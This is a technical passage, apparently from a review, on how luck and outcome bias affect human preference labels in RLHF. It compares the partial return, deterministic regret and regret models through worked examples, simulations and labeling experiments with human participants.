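The justification also weakens as the labeler sees more attempts. If the labeler has already watched ten attempts, nine of them successful, another fall should lower the estimate by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

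To show that a labeler or any other rater is biased, then, a critic would have to establish that the rater knew:

- what the decision maker chose, and what else they could have chosen;
- how likely each result was under each option, using the task's real probabilities for an artificial agent and the probabilities a person could reasonably have known for a human;
- how much each result was worth, including what it made possible later;
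- anything else about the situation that affected which option was best.

The rater would also need to be able to work out roughly what this information implied and have no good reason to doubt it. The question would also have to be about the decision.

Few labelers are likely to know all of this. Christiano and colleagues' contractors, who worked quickly from a short description, may often have had to work out the odds from the clips. It would be unfair to call such a labeler biased merely for using the final state, and some evidence suggests that seeing consequences can improve labels. But a reasonable inference can still be wrong. In the icy lane, a labeler who can't see which way the agent steered will mark down a good step if the agent slipped. The engineer who fits a reward function to that label can't tell that the labeler was guessing at the action.

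## Separating luck from decision quality in an agent's segment

The rewards in a segment depend partly on the agent's actions and partly on chance. Someone who knows the task's rewards and probabilities can separate the two exactly with a few lines of algebra. This helps predict when labels based on outcomes will only slow an agent's learning and when they will teach it the wrong action.

### Three scores for a segment

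Knox and colleagues define three scores that a labeler might be using, knowingly or not, to compare segments. They build them from the rewards r, the state values V\* and the action values Q\*:

Partial return = sum of r

Deterministic regret = V\*(start state) − [sum of r + V\*(end state)]

Regret = sum of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

The sums run over the steps of the segment, and s and a are the state and action at each step.

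Partial return can rank segments oddly when one ends before the consequences occur. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding toward a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's reward, so that car has the lower partial return even though it escaped.

Deterministic regret corrects this by including the value of the end state. It measures how far the agent's rewards plus the value of its end state fall short of what it could have expected at the start. If chance plays no part, it is zero when every action was the best available and positive otherwise. In a task with chance events, it can be negative, because a lucky agent can end up with more than it could have expected.

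Regret compares the expected value of each action with that of the best action in the same state, regardless of what happened afterward. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when every action was optimal. Because lower regret is better, the regret-based preference model uses negative regret as the segment's score in the logistic rule.

All three scores give the same preference when two segments start in the same state, contain no chance events, and end in states where no further reward is possible. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that the value of the start state cancels out when both segments share it.

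### The luck in each step

Write s′ for the state the agent lands in after a step. The luck term is what the step delivered, including the prospects from s′, minus what the action was expected to deliver:

luck = [r + V\*(s′)] − Q\*(s, a)

The regret for the same step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a). Subtracting it from the luck term removes Q\*:

luck − regret = r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

Now add up both sides over the whole segment. Every state between the start and the end is where one step lands and the next begins, so its value is added once and subtracted once. These values cancel, leaving

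partial return + V\*(end state) − V\*(start state) = −regret + total luck.

The left side is deterministic regret with its sign reversed, so

deterministic regret = regret − total luck.

A labeler who judges segments by deterministic regret is therefore judging the agent's choices and its luck together.

Suppose an agent in the icy lane steps successfully from the start to the middle square and then moves again. The start is worth 0.56 and the middle square 0.75, so the first step already includes 0.19 of good luck.

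| Second move | Where it ends | Partial return | Deterministic regret | Regret | Total luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | Goal | 1 | −0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Toward the goal | Hole | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | −0.56 |
| Toward a hole | Goal | 1 | −0.44 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Toward a hole | Hole | 0 | 0.56 | 0.55 | −0.01 |

An agent that steered toward the goal and reached it has the same partial return and deterministic regret as one that steered toward a hole and slid onto the goal. Only regret distinguishes the two. The agent that steered toward a hole and fell in had almost no bad luck overall, because its second move was worth only 0.20 to begin with.

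*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives a similar formula for a complete run. It treats chance as an imaginary second player, called nature, that picks the next state after each of the agent's actions. The total reward is then the sum of the reward expected at the start, the effect of the agent's actions (skill), and the effect of nature's choices (luck).

Their formula is more general because it works with state values calculated for any policy, not just the best one. But it is also narrower, because the reward for a step in their setting depends only on the state and action, so luck affects only the next state. Knox and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the next state as well.

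For any given state and action, luck averages out to zero, because Q\* is by definition the average of r + V\*(s′). Averaging the deterministic regret over many recordings of the same action would therefore give the true regret. But a single recording shows only the combined effect of choice and luck, and separating them requires the task's probabilities. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) describes how a learner that isn't told which policy produced each segment may attribute a difference in outcomes to chance when one agent made worse choices.

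*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the confusion of luck with decision quality does not arise in deterministic settings such as text generation, where the next state is just the existing text plus the model's latest choice. Every luck term is then zero, so regret equals deterministic regret.

### A safe action and a risky one

Knox and colleagues prove a result about luck using a task with a single choice. The safe action gives a reward of 0, and the risky action gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. Neither action leads to any further reward.

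The risky action pays 0.5 on average, which makes it the better choice, and the start state is therefore worth 0.5.

| Recording | Partial return | Deterministic regret | Regret | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Risky action, wins | 11 | −10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Risky action, loses | −10 | 10.5 | 0 | −10.5 |

A labeler who judges by partial return or deterministic regret ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last. A labeler who judges by regret ranks the win and the loss equally, above the safe action.

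Now suppose that a win is worth 9 instead of 11. The risky action is then worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should take the safe action. But a labeler who judges outcomes and never makes a mistake still ranks the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss, so every label is the same as before. However many of these labels a learner collects, it can't infer from them whether a win is worth 11 or 9, or which action is best.

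Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited labels generated by it, covering every possible pair of segments, always determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. This example shows that partial return is not identifiable when labelers make no mistakes. Deterministic regret has the same weakness in tasks with chance events.

Regret is identifiable, meaning that a full set of labels reveals all the optimal actions, because the segments that a labeler who goes by regret ranks highest are exactly those in which every action was optimal. For example, when the winning payment drops from 11 to 9, this labeler switches from preferring the risky action to preferring the safe one. The proof also covers labelers who make mistakes, as long as they choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and show no preference between segments with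 equal regret.

This advantage of regret labels comes from the labeler's knowledge. To rank the two actions by regret, the labeler must know that the risky one has the higher average reward. A labeler who judges outcomes only needs to know that 11 is more than 0 and 0 is more than −10.

### Ranking outcomes and measuring them

If someone prefers apples to bread and bread to cake, we can't tell from this ordinal ranking whether they would swap the bread for a coin flip between an apple and a piece of cake. That depends on how much they prefer each food to the next, which requires a cardinal measure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to derive such a measure from people's choices between gambles, whereas labels based on outcomes compare only the gambles' results.

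Mistakes in the labels can supply some of the missing information. Under the logistic rule, mistakes become rarer as the gap between two segments grows, so the size of the gap can be estimated from how often they occur. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that labels without mistakes contain only ordinal information about rewards, and that logistic mistakes add cardinal information. They caution that this depends heavily on the precise form of the mistakes.

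In the safe-or-risky task, a small amount of random error can hide the information a learner needs. A labeler who follows the logistic rule would choose the safe action over an 11-point win about once in 60,000 comparisons, and a 10-point loss over the safe action about once in 22,000. A learner must tell these two frequencies apart to discover that the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. If labelers also pressed a random button once in every thousand comparisons, almost all of the mistakes in the data would be accidents. Knox and colleagues call relying on such precisely structured noise "an undesirable crutch".

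Longer segments offer another way out. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) argues that labelers do not need to compare gambles if they can compare very long trajectories, because a long trajectory contains different outcomes in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose an agent could repeat the safe-or-risky choice 20 times in one segment. Ten wins and ten losses would total 10 points if a win paid 11, and −10 points if it paid 9. A labeler comparing these totals with 20 safe choices would change their answer, revealing which action was better. This can't happen in the task used for the proof, because it allows only one choice. (Comparing batches of separate runs uses the same idea.)

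Poor results with partial return are not always due to luck. If some runs are longer than others, adding the same amount to every reward can change the best policy without changing the preference between any two segments of equal length. For example, an agent that loses a point on every step should hurry to the goal, but one that gains a point on every step should avoid reaching it.

### Tests with simulated labelers

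To check the theory, Knox and colleagues simulated labelers in 25-square grids with chance events. Each grid had one safe square that ended the task with a reward of 50 points. It also had one, two or seven risky squares that ended the task with either a high or a low reward, each with probability 1/2. Each move that didn't end the task subtracted one point.

They tried four pairs of payments, with ten grids for each. In every grid, a simulated labeler compared 3,000 pairs of segments, each containing three random actions. A learner then fitted a reward function to the labels, assuming the same preference model that had produced them. They then checked whether the best policy for the fitted rewards was near optimal, meaning it scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is no better than moving at random.

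| High and low payments | Average payment | Near-optimal with regret labels | With partial return labels, no mistakes | With partial return labels, logistic mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −50 | −24.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 and −50 | 475 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 and −1 | 49.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 and −1,000 | −450 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

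Regret labels succeeded in every grid, whether or not the labeler made mistakes.

Partial return labels succeeded in the cases where one would expect a ranking of outcomes to be enough. With payments of 1 and −50, even the better result is worse than the safe square's 50. With payments of 100 and −1, the risky squares are worth almost exactly as much as the safe one on average, so a wrong choice lowers the average return only slightly. In the other two cases, the high payment is better than 50 and the low payment is worse, so the best choice depends on the size of each difference.

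Other parts of the table are harder to explain. Outcomes rank in the same order with payments of 1,000 and −50 as with 100 and −1,000, so a learner that always took the risk should have succeeded in the first case, and one that always avoided it should have succeeded in the second. Without mistakes in the labels, the partial return learner failed in both. It is also unclear why mistakes helped only at 100 and −1,000. One possible reason is that the gaps at 1,000 and −50 are so large that a logistic labeler would almost never choose one of the three final results over a better one.

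The tests confirm that partial return can fail badly in tasks with chance events, but ten small grids per case can't show how often it would fail elsewhere. The regret labelers also had perfect knowledge of the best policy, which a person watching short clips would not have.

### When luck only adds noise

Smaller amounts of luck are often harmless. The numbers in the remaining worked examples are invented for illustration. In each example, both segments start from the same state and end the task, so partial return and deterministic regret give the same preference, and "outcome" can refer to either.

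Suppose that one agent's choices are worth 1 point more than another's on average. Each segment also contains luck, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. A labeler always picks the segment with the better outcome. The difference between the two amounts of luck has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, so the probability that the better choices also have the better outcome is

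Φ(1 / 7.1) ≈ 56%,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

A single label is therefore only slightly better than a coin toss at identifying the right segment, but collecting more labels helps because each is right more than half the time. One label would be enough if luck played no part, but with luck it takes about 210 to have a 95% chance that the majority is right.

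Even with unlimited labels, the fitted scores would be compressed, because the score difference that best fits a 56% preference under the logistic rule is about 0.23, not 1. This doesn't matter if an agent has only these two options, since it still learns which one is better, but it can matter when different actions involve different amounts of luck.

For example, suppose action A yields 1 on average, with normally distributed luck of standard deviation 5, while B always yields 0.5 and C always yields 0. Labelers who choose the better outcome prefer A to B 54% of the time, A to C 58% of the time and B to C every time. The majority is right about every pair. But if a learner is trained on each pair equally often and gives each action a single score, it ranks B above A, because B wins 73% of its comparisons and A wins only 56%.

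Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result behind this example. They study learners that lack some information that influenced the labels, such as a labeler's income. They call this information hidden context. When such a learner fits the standard preference model, it ranks the options by their average probability of being preferred to the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, and it can differ from a ranking by average value. Luck is likewise hidden context for a learner that scores actions without data on how chance turned out, though the paper is not about luck in an agent's environment.

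They also prove that the ranking is correct when the hidden factor adds noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. The distribution can be skewed. If two actions carry the same small risk of disaster, each is equally likely to suffer it, so the comparisons still favour the better action. The ranking can be wrong when only one of the actions carries that risk.

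### When luck misleads

Consider another choice between a safe action that pays 0 and a risky one. This time, the risky action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Its average payment is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1,

so the safe action is better. A labeler who compares outcomes by the logistic rule prefers the risky action 73% of the time after a win and almost never after a loss. Overall, the labeler prefers it

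0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 0.0% ≈ 66%

of the time. A labeler who made no mistakes would prefer it 90% of the time.

If the learner gives each action a single score, the best-fitting score for the risky action is about 0.65 higher than for the safe one. An agent trained on those scores always chooses the risky action and loses 1.1 points per choice on average. More labels only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong ranking, because the share of labels favouring the risky action converges to 66%.

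The size of the possible loss makes hardly any difference to the labels:

| Payment after a loss | Average value of the risky action | Labels preferring the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.4 | 65.9% |
| −9 | 0 | 65.8% |
| −20 | −1.1 | 65.8% |
| −200 | −19.1 | 65.8% |

This happens because a label records only which outcome the labeler preferred, and the logistic rule is almost flat once the gap is large. A labeler who nearly always rejects a loss of 5 can't reject a loss of 200 much more often. The luck terms still average to zero, but the learner averages labels rather than outcomes. If labelers gave each recording a numerical rating equal to its outcome, the average rating for the risky action would be −1.1, and the learner would get the right answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for hidden context, that fitting numerical ratings by least squares recovers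 the average value.

Labelers undervalue rare gains in the same way. If the risky action instead lost 1 point with probability 0.9 and gained 20 otherwise, it would be worth 1.1 points on average, but labelers would prefer it only 34% of the time. Labels of this kind therefore lead an agent to neglect rare, large outcomes rather than making it reckless or timid in general.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example in which the outcome depends on the person rather than on luck. A company trains a chatbot to advise students applying to college, using feedback from customers who mostly have high incomes. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly and a minority loses a great deal, much as the risky action usually gains a little and occasionally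 loses a lot.

### Which learners are misled

The learner in the last example had no data on which recordings of the risky action ended in a loss. A learner that fits rewards to the resulting states could separate the losses from the wins. It would find that labelers prefer a win to the safe action 73% of the time, which the logistic rule converts to a reward gap of 1. With enough labels, it could also find that a loss is 20 points worse than the safe action. An agent trained on these rewards gets wins and losses at their true frequencies, so it learns that the risky action is worth 1.1 points less than the safe one on average and avoids it.

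This recovery requires that the reward function can distinguish a winning state from a losing one, that labelers make mistakes, and that the learner models those mistakes correctly. If labelers made no mistakes, the learner could infer only that a win is worth more than 0 and a loss less, as in the proof by Knox and colleagues.

It may also take many labels. The safe action is better only if a loss subtracts more than 9 points. If a loss subtracted exactly 9 points, a labeler would choose the losing recording over the safe one about once in 8,100 comparisons. To be 95% confident that the loss is larger than that, the learner would need about 24,000 comparisons with losing recordings and no mistakes. Only one risky recording in ten ends in a loss, so the learner would need around 240,000 comparisons in all.

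Intermediate outcomes make a gap of 20 points much easier to measure. If other segments in the same task ended at −4, −8, −12 and −16, labelers would choose the worse of two neighbouring outcomes about once in 56 comparisons. The learner could estimate each 4-point gap from a few hundred or a few thousand labels and add the gaps together.

A learner that uses the regret model does worse here, even if its input includes the resulting states. Regret depends on the action, not its outcome, so the learner has to give winning and losing recordings of the risky action the same score. Its best fit matches the overall 66% preference for the risky action, so it wrongly ranks that action above the safe one. The regret model requires labelers who judge decisions. Such labelers would assign the risky action a regret of 1.1 and, under the logistic rule, prefer the safe action 75% of the time, whether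 or not the risk paid off.

The table shows which action each kind of learner ends up preferring, and by how much, given unlimited labels from labelers who follow the logistic rule.

| What the learner does | Labelers judge outcomes | Labelers judge decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each action a single score | Risky, by 0.65 | Safe, by 1.1 |
| Fits rewards to resulting states, using partial return | Safe, by 1.1 | Safe, by 1.1 |
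| Fits rewards to resulting states, using regret | Risky, by 0.65 | Safe, by 1.1 |

In this task, a learner using partial return chooses correctly even when labelers judge decisions. It gives both results of the risky action a reward of −1.1, which is actually the action's expected shortfall compared with the best available action. This quantity is called the optimal advantage, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner treats it as a reward. In principle, the mistake can be harmless, because optimal advantages are never above zero and are exactly zero for optimal actions, so an agent that maximises their sum still acts optimally. But if small fitting errors gave a loop of useless moves a score slightly above zero, the agent could gain by repeating it forever.

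The table covers a single choice with known odds. Partial return loses its advantage in longer tasks where segments end before the consequences occur. Knox and colleagues suggest that deterministic regret may be a suitable model for labelers who judge observed outcomes in such tasks, because it includes luck as well as the values of the start and end states.

Knox and colleagues tested mismatches between labelers and learners in 100 simulated tasks, though they didn't test this exact problem. Each model learned best from labels it had generated itself. When the labels came from the other model, partial return learned better from regret labels than regret did from partial return labels. The table has the same asymmetry, but luck can't have caused it in their tests, which had no chance events.

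*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulates a robot moving among people, where each action can lead by chance to several outcomes. The simulated labelers either weigh outcomes by their true probabilities or distort values and probabilities as in prospect theory. Learners recovered better rewards when they assumed the kind of labeler that had produced the labels. These labelers judged risks rather than the results of single recordings, so the experiment supports matching the model to the labeler in general but doesn't test outcome bias.

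Learners that watch demonstrations instead of comparing segments also make mistakes about chance. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such learners, includes one called RiskyPath. Many of these learners assume that a demonstrator can reliably follow any high-reward path, which is false when the environment is partly random, and so they may conclude that the reward favours the risky path.

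To choose the right preference model, an engineer therefore needs to know whether labelers are judging outcomes or decisions. Agreement among the labelers doesn't show which. In the skewed example, a 66% preference for the risky action could come from people who compared outcomes, or from people who judged the decision and believed the risky action was worth 0.65 more.

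## What labelers judge when luck affects the final state

Researchers can't tell whether labelers judge outcomes or decisions unless the task allows good decisions to end badly or bad ones to end well. Much of the human data on agent segments comes from tasks that don't allow this. One experiment that added chance had only ten people in each group and gave mixed results.

### A delivery game without luck

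Knox and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to compare segments from a delivery game. A vehicle drives around a grid one square at a time. Each move subtracts 1 point on plain road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point, and a roadblock subtracts 1 more. The game ends when the vehicle reaches its destination, which earns 50 points, or hits a sheep, which loses 50.

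Regret predicted people's preferences better than partial return did, and reward functions learned with the regret model tended to produce better driving. So these labelers probably considered where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it scored during the clip. Two vehicles that each lose three points have the same partial return, but one that drove toward its destination is better placed than one that drove away from it.

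However, every move in this game has a fixed result, so a labeler who judges decisions gives the same answers as one who judges how well the vehicle ended up. Labelers therefore could not have shown outcome bias in this task.

Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either way, and that training or the design of the labeling screen can influence which they do.

### Changing what people judge

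Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and two colleagues followed up this suspicion in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tried four ways of moving people toward a chosen preference model, using the delivery game:

- They displayed each segment's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling anyone to use it. In this experiment 39 people saw partial return, 43 saw regret, and 42 saw neither.
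- They trained people to calculate one of the two scores and choose by it, with feedback on practice pairs. Each group had ten people, including a control group that received no such training.
- They gave new groups the same training, but then collected labels in a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth.
- They changed only the question. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

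The table shows how often each model correctly predicted people's preferences, assuming that they always chose the segment with the better score.

| What changed | Partial return: control group | Partial return: after the change | Regret: control group | Regret: after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
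| Training in another game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret predicted more preferences than partial return did, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This agrees with the earlier finding by Knox and colleagues. All four changes moved people toward partial return, but only showing people the scores and training them in the same game clearly moved them toward regret. Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect (p = 0.69), perhaps because people already judged roughly that way.

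Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. People who received it found it harder to stay focused than people trained in partial return, and felt less able to calculate their score. Yet they agreed more often with the rule they had learned, with an average rating of 6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for partial return. Judging a segment by its prospects seems to come naturally, even if calculating those prospects is tiring.

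To teach regret, the researchers told people to choose the path with the highest "biggest possible final score", meaning the points scored so far plus the most the vehicle could still earn. This rule gives the right answer in a game without chance, but in a game with chance it would reward a vehicle for being lucky, because a lucky vehicle has more points or better prospects. Someone who learned the rule well and then applied it to such a game would be judging outcomes.

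### Adding tunnels to the game

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added chance to the delivery game. Their new map had tunnels, and a vehicle that entered one came out of another at random, at no extra cost. Entering a tunnel was a good decision far from the destination, because it might save a long drive, but a bad one close to the destination, because the vehicle might come out farther away.

The study measured how well a segment turned out by its change in expected return, which is deterministic regret with its sign reversed. It compared this score with ordinary regret, which ignores luck.

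In an invented example, a vehicle would finish with an average of 38 points if it kept driving. It could instead enter a tunnel with three equally likely exits, which lead to average final scores of 47, 46 and 36 points. Entering the tunnel is the better decision because its overall average is 43 points.

| Recording | Expected final score | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, best exit | 47 | 4 | 0 |
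| Tunnel, middle exit | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Tunnel, worst exit | 36 | −7 | 0 |
| Keeps driving | 38 | −5 | 5 |

Comparing the last two recordings would help show whether a labeler is judging outcomes or decisions. Under the logistic rule, a labeler who judges outcomes has an 88% chance of preferring the vehicle that kept driving, while one who judges decisions has a 99% chance of preferring the vehicle that entered the tunnel. Comparing the first and third recordings would test outcome bias more directly, since both vehicles made the same move from the same place and differed only in luck.

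The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers, and assigned ten to each of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral question for the control group.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to make people judge by regret.
- "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge by change in expected return, by drawing attention to the points scored and to where the vehicle ended up.

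Each participant compared 50 pairs of short segments. The two segments in a pair began in the same place.

### Results of the tunnel experiment

Neither question clearly had its intended effect. The regret model fit the preferences of people asked about decision-making slightly better than it fit the control group's, on a measure that accounts for how confident each prediction is, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The model correctly predicted fewer of their preferences, 61.2% compared with 65.9% for the control group, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

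The "start with" question did no better at getting people to judge by change in expected return. The model based on that change correctly predicted 69.4% of their preferences, compared with 67.8% in the control group, and the difference in fit was again not significant (p = 0.88). The question did significantly improve the fit of the regret model, though this was not its purpose. The article reports p < 0.05 for this result in the main text and p < 0.01 in the appendix.

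The ten people asked where they would like to start may have answered more consistently than the others, which is a simpler explanation than that the question made them think about decisions. In their experiments without chance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argued that if a change had just helped people understand the game, that group's preferences would have been the easiest to predict under both models, and they were not. In the tunnel experiment, both models did fit the "start with" group best of the three.

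The researchers also learned reward functions from the labels and checked how often these led to near-optimal driving. With the change-in-expected-return model, labels from the "start with" question succeeded more often than the control group's labels. With the regret model, labels from the decision-making question did better than the control group's when there were many labels, but no better and sometimes worse when there were few. The wording of a question can therefore improve a learned reward function even when it has no clear effect on how well the intended model fits, although with groups this small, the improvement could also reflect who happened to be in each group.

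In this experiment, the control group's answers come closest to showing what labelers do unprompted. Change in expected return predicted 67.8% of them and regret predicted 65.9%, a gap of fewer than ten labels out of at most 500. The two models can disagree only when at least one vehicle has entered a tunnel, and many of the segments probably contained no tunnel, so the small gap may not mean that people paid about as much attention to decisions as to outcomes.

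How to interpret the gap depends on how often the models disagreed. Leaving ties aside, labelers sided with the outcome in about 60% of the disputed pairs if the models disagreed about one pair in ten, and in about 97% if they disagreed about only one in fifty. The published percentages pool all the pairs, so they are compatible both with labelers who mostly ignore luck and with labelers who judge almost entirely by it.

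How the researchers screened participants could also matter. They removed anyone who ever preferred a segment that ended at a sheep to one that did not. This is a sensible test of attention in a game without chance, where running into a sheep is always a mistake. But one of their illustrations of a game with chance has a sheep on a tunnel exit, so a vehicle can end there after a good decision. On such a map, the rule would remove people for answering the decision-making question correctly, and the remaining participants would look more focused on outcomes than labelers really are.

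### Beliefs about what comes next

The scores in the tunnel experiment assume that labelers know how valuable each position is. Real labelers have to guess, and several recent accounts of labeling try to include those guesses.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of its rewards plus their own estimate of the rewards still to come. That estimate may be wrong. In their example, a robot searches a grid for treasure and receives a small negative reward for each step. It takes one step left in the first segment, toward what looks like a dead end, and two steps right in the second, toward the treasure. Most people would prefer the second segment, although its total reward is lower. But someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right,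 would prefer the first.

Suppose the grid does not wrap around, but the labeler thinks it does. A learner that uses the regret model and knows the true map will infer that the labeler sees a large reward at the left edge. A learner that uses the bootstrapped model fits both the rewards and the labeler's estimates of future reward, so it can attribute the choice to a mistaken belief and still learn that the labeler wants the treasure.

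Under this model, luck affects which recording labelers prefer. If two vehicles enter the same tunnel and one happens to come out closer to the destination, a labeler who values the closer position will prefer that vehicle's recording. This is not necessarily a mistake, since the closer position is better. The learner can treat the preference as evidence of where the labeler wants the vehicle to be, without concluding that one vehicle made the better decision.

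Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions, a reward function recovered in this way matches the labeler's goals even if the labeler's beliefs are wrong. The first is that some reward function describes what the labeler wants in the long run. The second is that the labeler imagines a particular future following each segment, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer its imagined future. Marklund and Van Roy support the method with computational tests and point to results from Christiano and colleagues, in which the learned rewards seemed to include rewards that people expected later. Those results are some evidence that labelers look ahead, but not that they respond to luck as the model predicts.

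In a second account, labelers rate an action by how well it would work out for the agent they imagine, rather than for one that always acts optimally. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, using the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one.

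They tested this with driving videos from a simulator. One group first watched a car obey the rules and overtake safely, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed 46 people in each group, using only answers given with extreme confidence.

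People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would have the more cautious average about 65% of the time, with ties split evenly. Neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video, so it is unclear whether the crash made people more cautious, the safe driving made them less cautious, or both.

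This study is evidence that beliefs about an agent affect labels, but its videos varied the car's apparent ability, not its luck. It still suggests another way for luck to affect labels. A labeler who sees a car crash may conclude that it drives badly, and then prefer caution in later, unrelated clips. That is reasonable if the car drifted out of its lane through poor control, but not if a gust of wind pushed it. The two can look the same on video, as slipping and bad steering can in the icy lane.

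Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation that shows why labelers' beliefs about an agent's ability matter. An agent crossed a small grid with cliffs, acting at random on some fraction of its steps. Simulated labelers assumed either the correct fraction or a wrong one. When the agent never acted at random, labels that assumed perfect control led to an average return of 7.92, while labels that assumed random actions half the time led to 3.47. When the agent did act at random half the time, assuming perfect control led to a lower return than assuming the correct fraction (−8.45, compared with −7.36). Correct beliefs usually gave the best result, but an agent that acted at random 10% of the time did better with labels that assumed it never acted at random.

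A third account comes from *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, in which Kim, Cho and colleagues argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. One illustration compares a decision that pays off but could easily have gone badly with one that pays less but would have worked out well in every imagined alternative. Kim and colleagues claim that people often prefer the second decision.

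People may sometimes discount luck by comparing a result with its alternatives, but that is hard to reconcile with Baron and Hershey's gambles, where participants knew exactly what else could have happened and still rated choices that won higher. Forgone outcomes also affected their ratings, so such comparisons do not ensure that people ignore luck.

The paper's experiments on human preferences used about 16,000 synthetic comparisons of answers written by language models. Its mathematics experiments used about 69,000 pairs in which the solution with the correct answer counted as better. Neither set of experiments tests what human labelers do. The paper's regret-based method usually outperformed a standard alternative, which is a reason to use it for training but not evidence about luck, because luck terms are zero in text generation.

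The table compares what each model implies for two recordings of the same action in the same situation, when one has a luckier result.

| Model | Which recording a labeler prefers | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Change in expected return | The luckier one | The tunnel experiment, which was inconclusive |
| Regret | Neither | The tunnel experiment, and tasks without luck |
| Bootstrapped return (Marklund and Van Roy) | The luckier one, if the labeler recognises its advantages | Indirect signs that labelers look ahead |
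| Belief about ability (Dandekar and colleagues) | Neither, unless the result changes the labeler's view of the agent | 138 people comparing driving videos, without varying luck |

### From small leanings to labels

Until someone runs a larger experiment in which luck affects the final state, psychological studies of outcome bias can help predict what labelers do. Any such prediction is tentative, because participants in those studies rated stories about people and did not compare recordings of agents.

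The first prediction concerns forced choices. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, students rated both cases equally in nearly half of the matched pairs. When their ratings differed, they rated the case with the successful outcome higher about 83% of the time.

The apparent advantage of a lucky outcome therefore depends heavily on how ties are handled. If labelers can answer "equally good" and ties count half for each side, the overall preference for success is 67.5% and the best-fitting gap between the scores is 0.73. Labelers who have to choose but break ties at random would produce the same gap on average. But if people who would have called the cases equal have slight preferences that lean the same way as everyone else's, a forced choice would produce an 83% preference and a gap of 1.56. Removing the "equally good" option could thus double the apparent advantage without changing anyone's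 opinion.

This may overstate the problem, because the students saw the matching cases far apart in a questionnaire. When Kneer and Machery's participants read about both mothers, 89% rated their actions equally wrong. If labelers rated the two recordings equal that often, and all the others favoured the luckier one, the overall preference would be 55.5% and the gap 0.22. That is a much smaller bias. But labelers would probably find it harder to recognise identical actions in two recordings than in two short stories.

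### The other recording as a foregone outcome

The second prediction is about how labelers see segments in pairs. In Baron and Hershey's gambles, ratings of a decision depended on the result of the option the decision maker had rejected. Both segments in a pair can seem to show the same situation. If one vehicle enters a tunnel and the other keeps driving from the same square, each recording seems to show what would have happened to the other vehicle if it had chosen differently.

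Suppose the vehicle that enters the tunnel comes out next to the destination. A labeler might think better of entering the tunnel because it worked, and also think worse of driving on because the driver missed that result. Both reactions favour the recording in which the vehicle enters the tunnel. In the gambles, the second effect was about half as large as the first. If both applied in full to a comparison, luck would affect the difference between the two ratings about one and a half times as much as it affects the rating of the risky choice alone.

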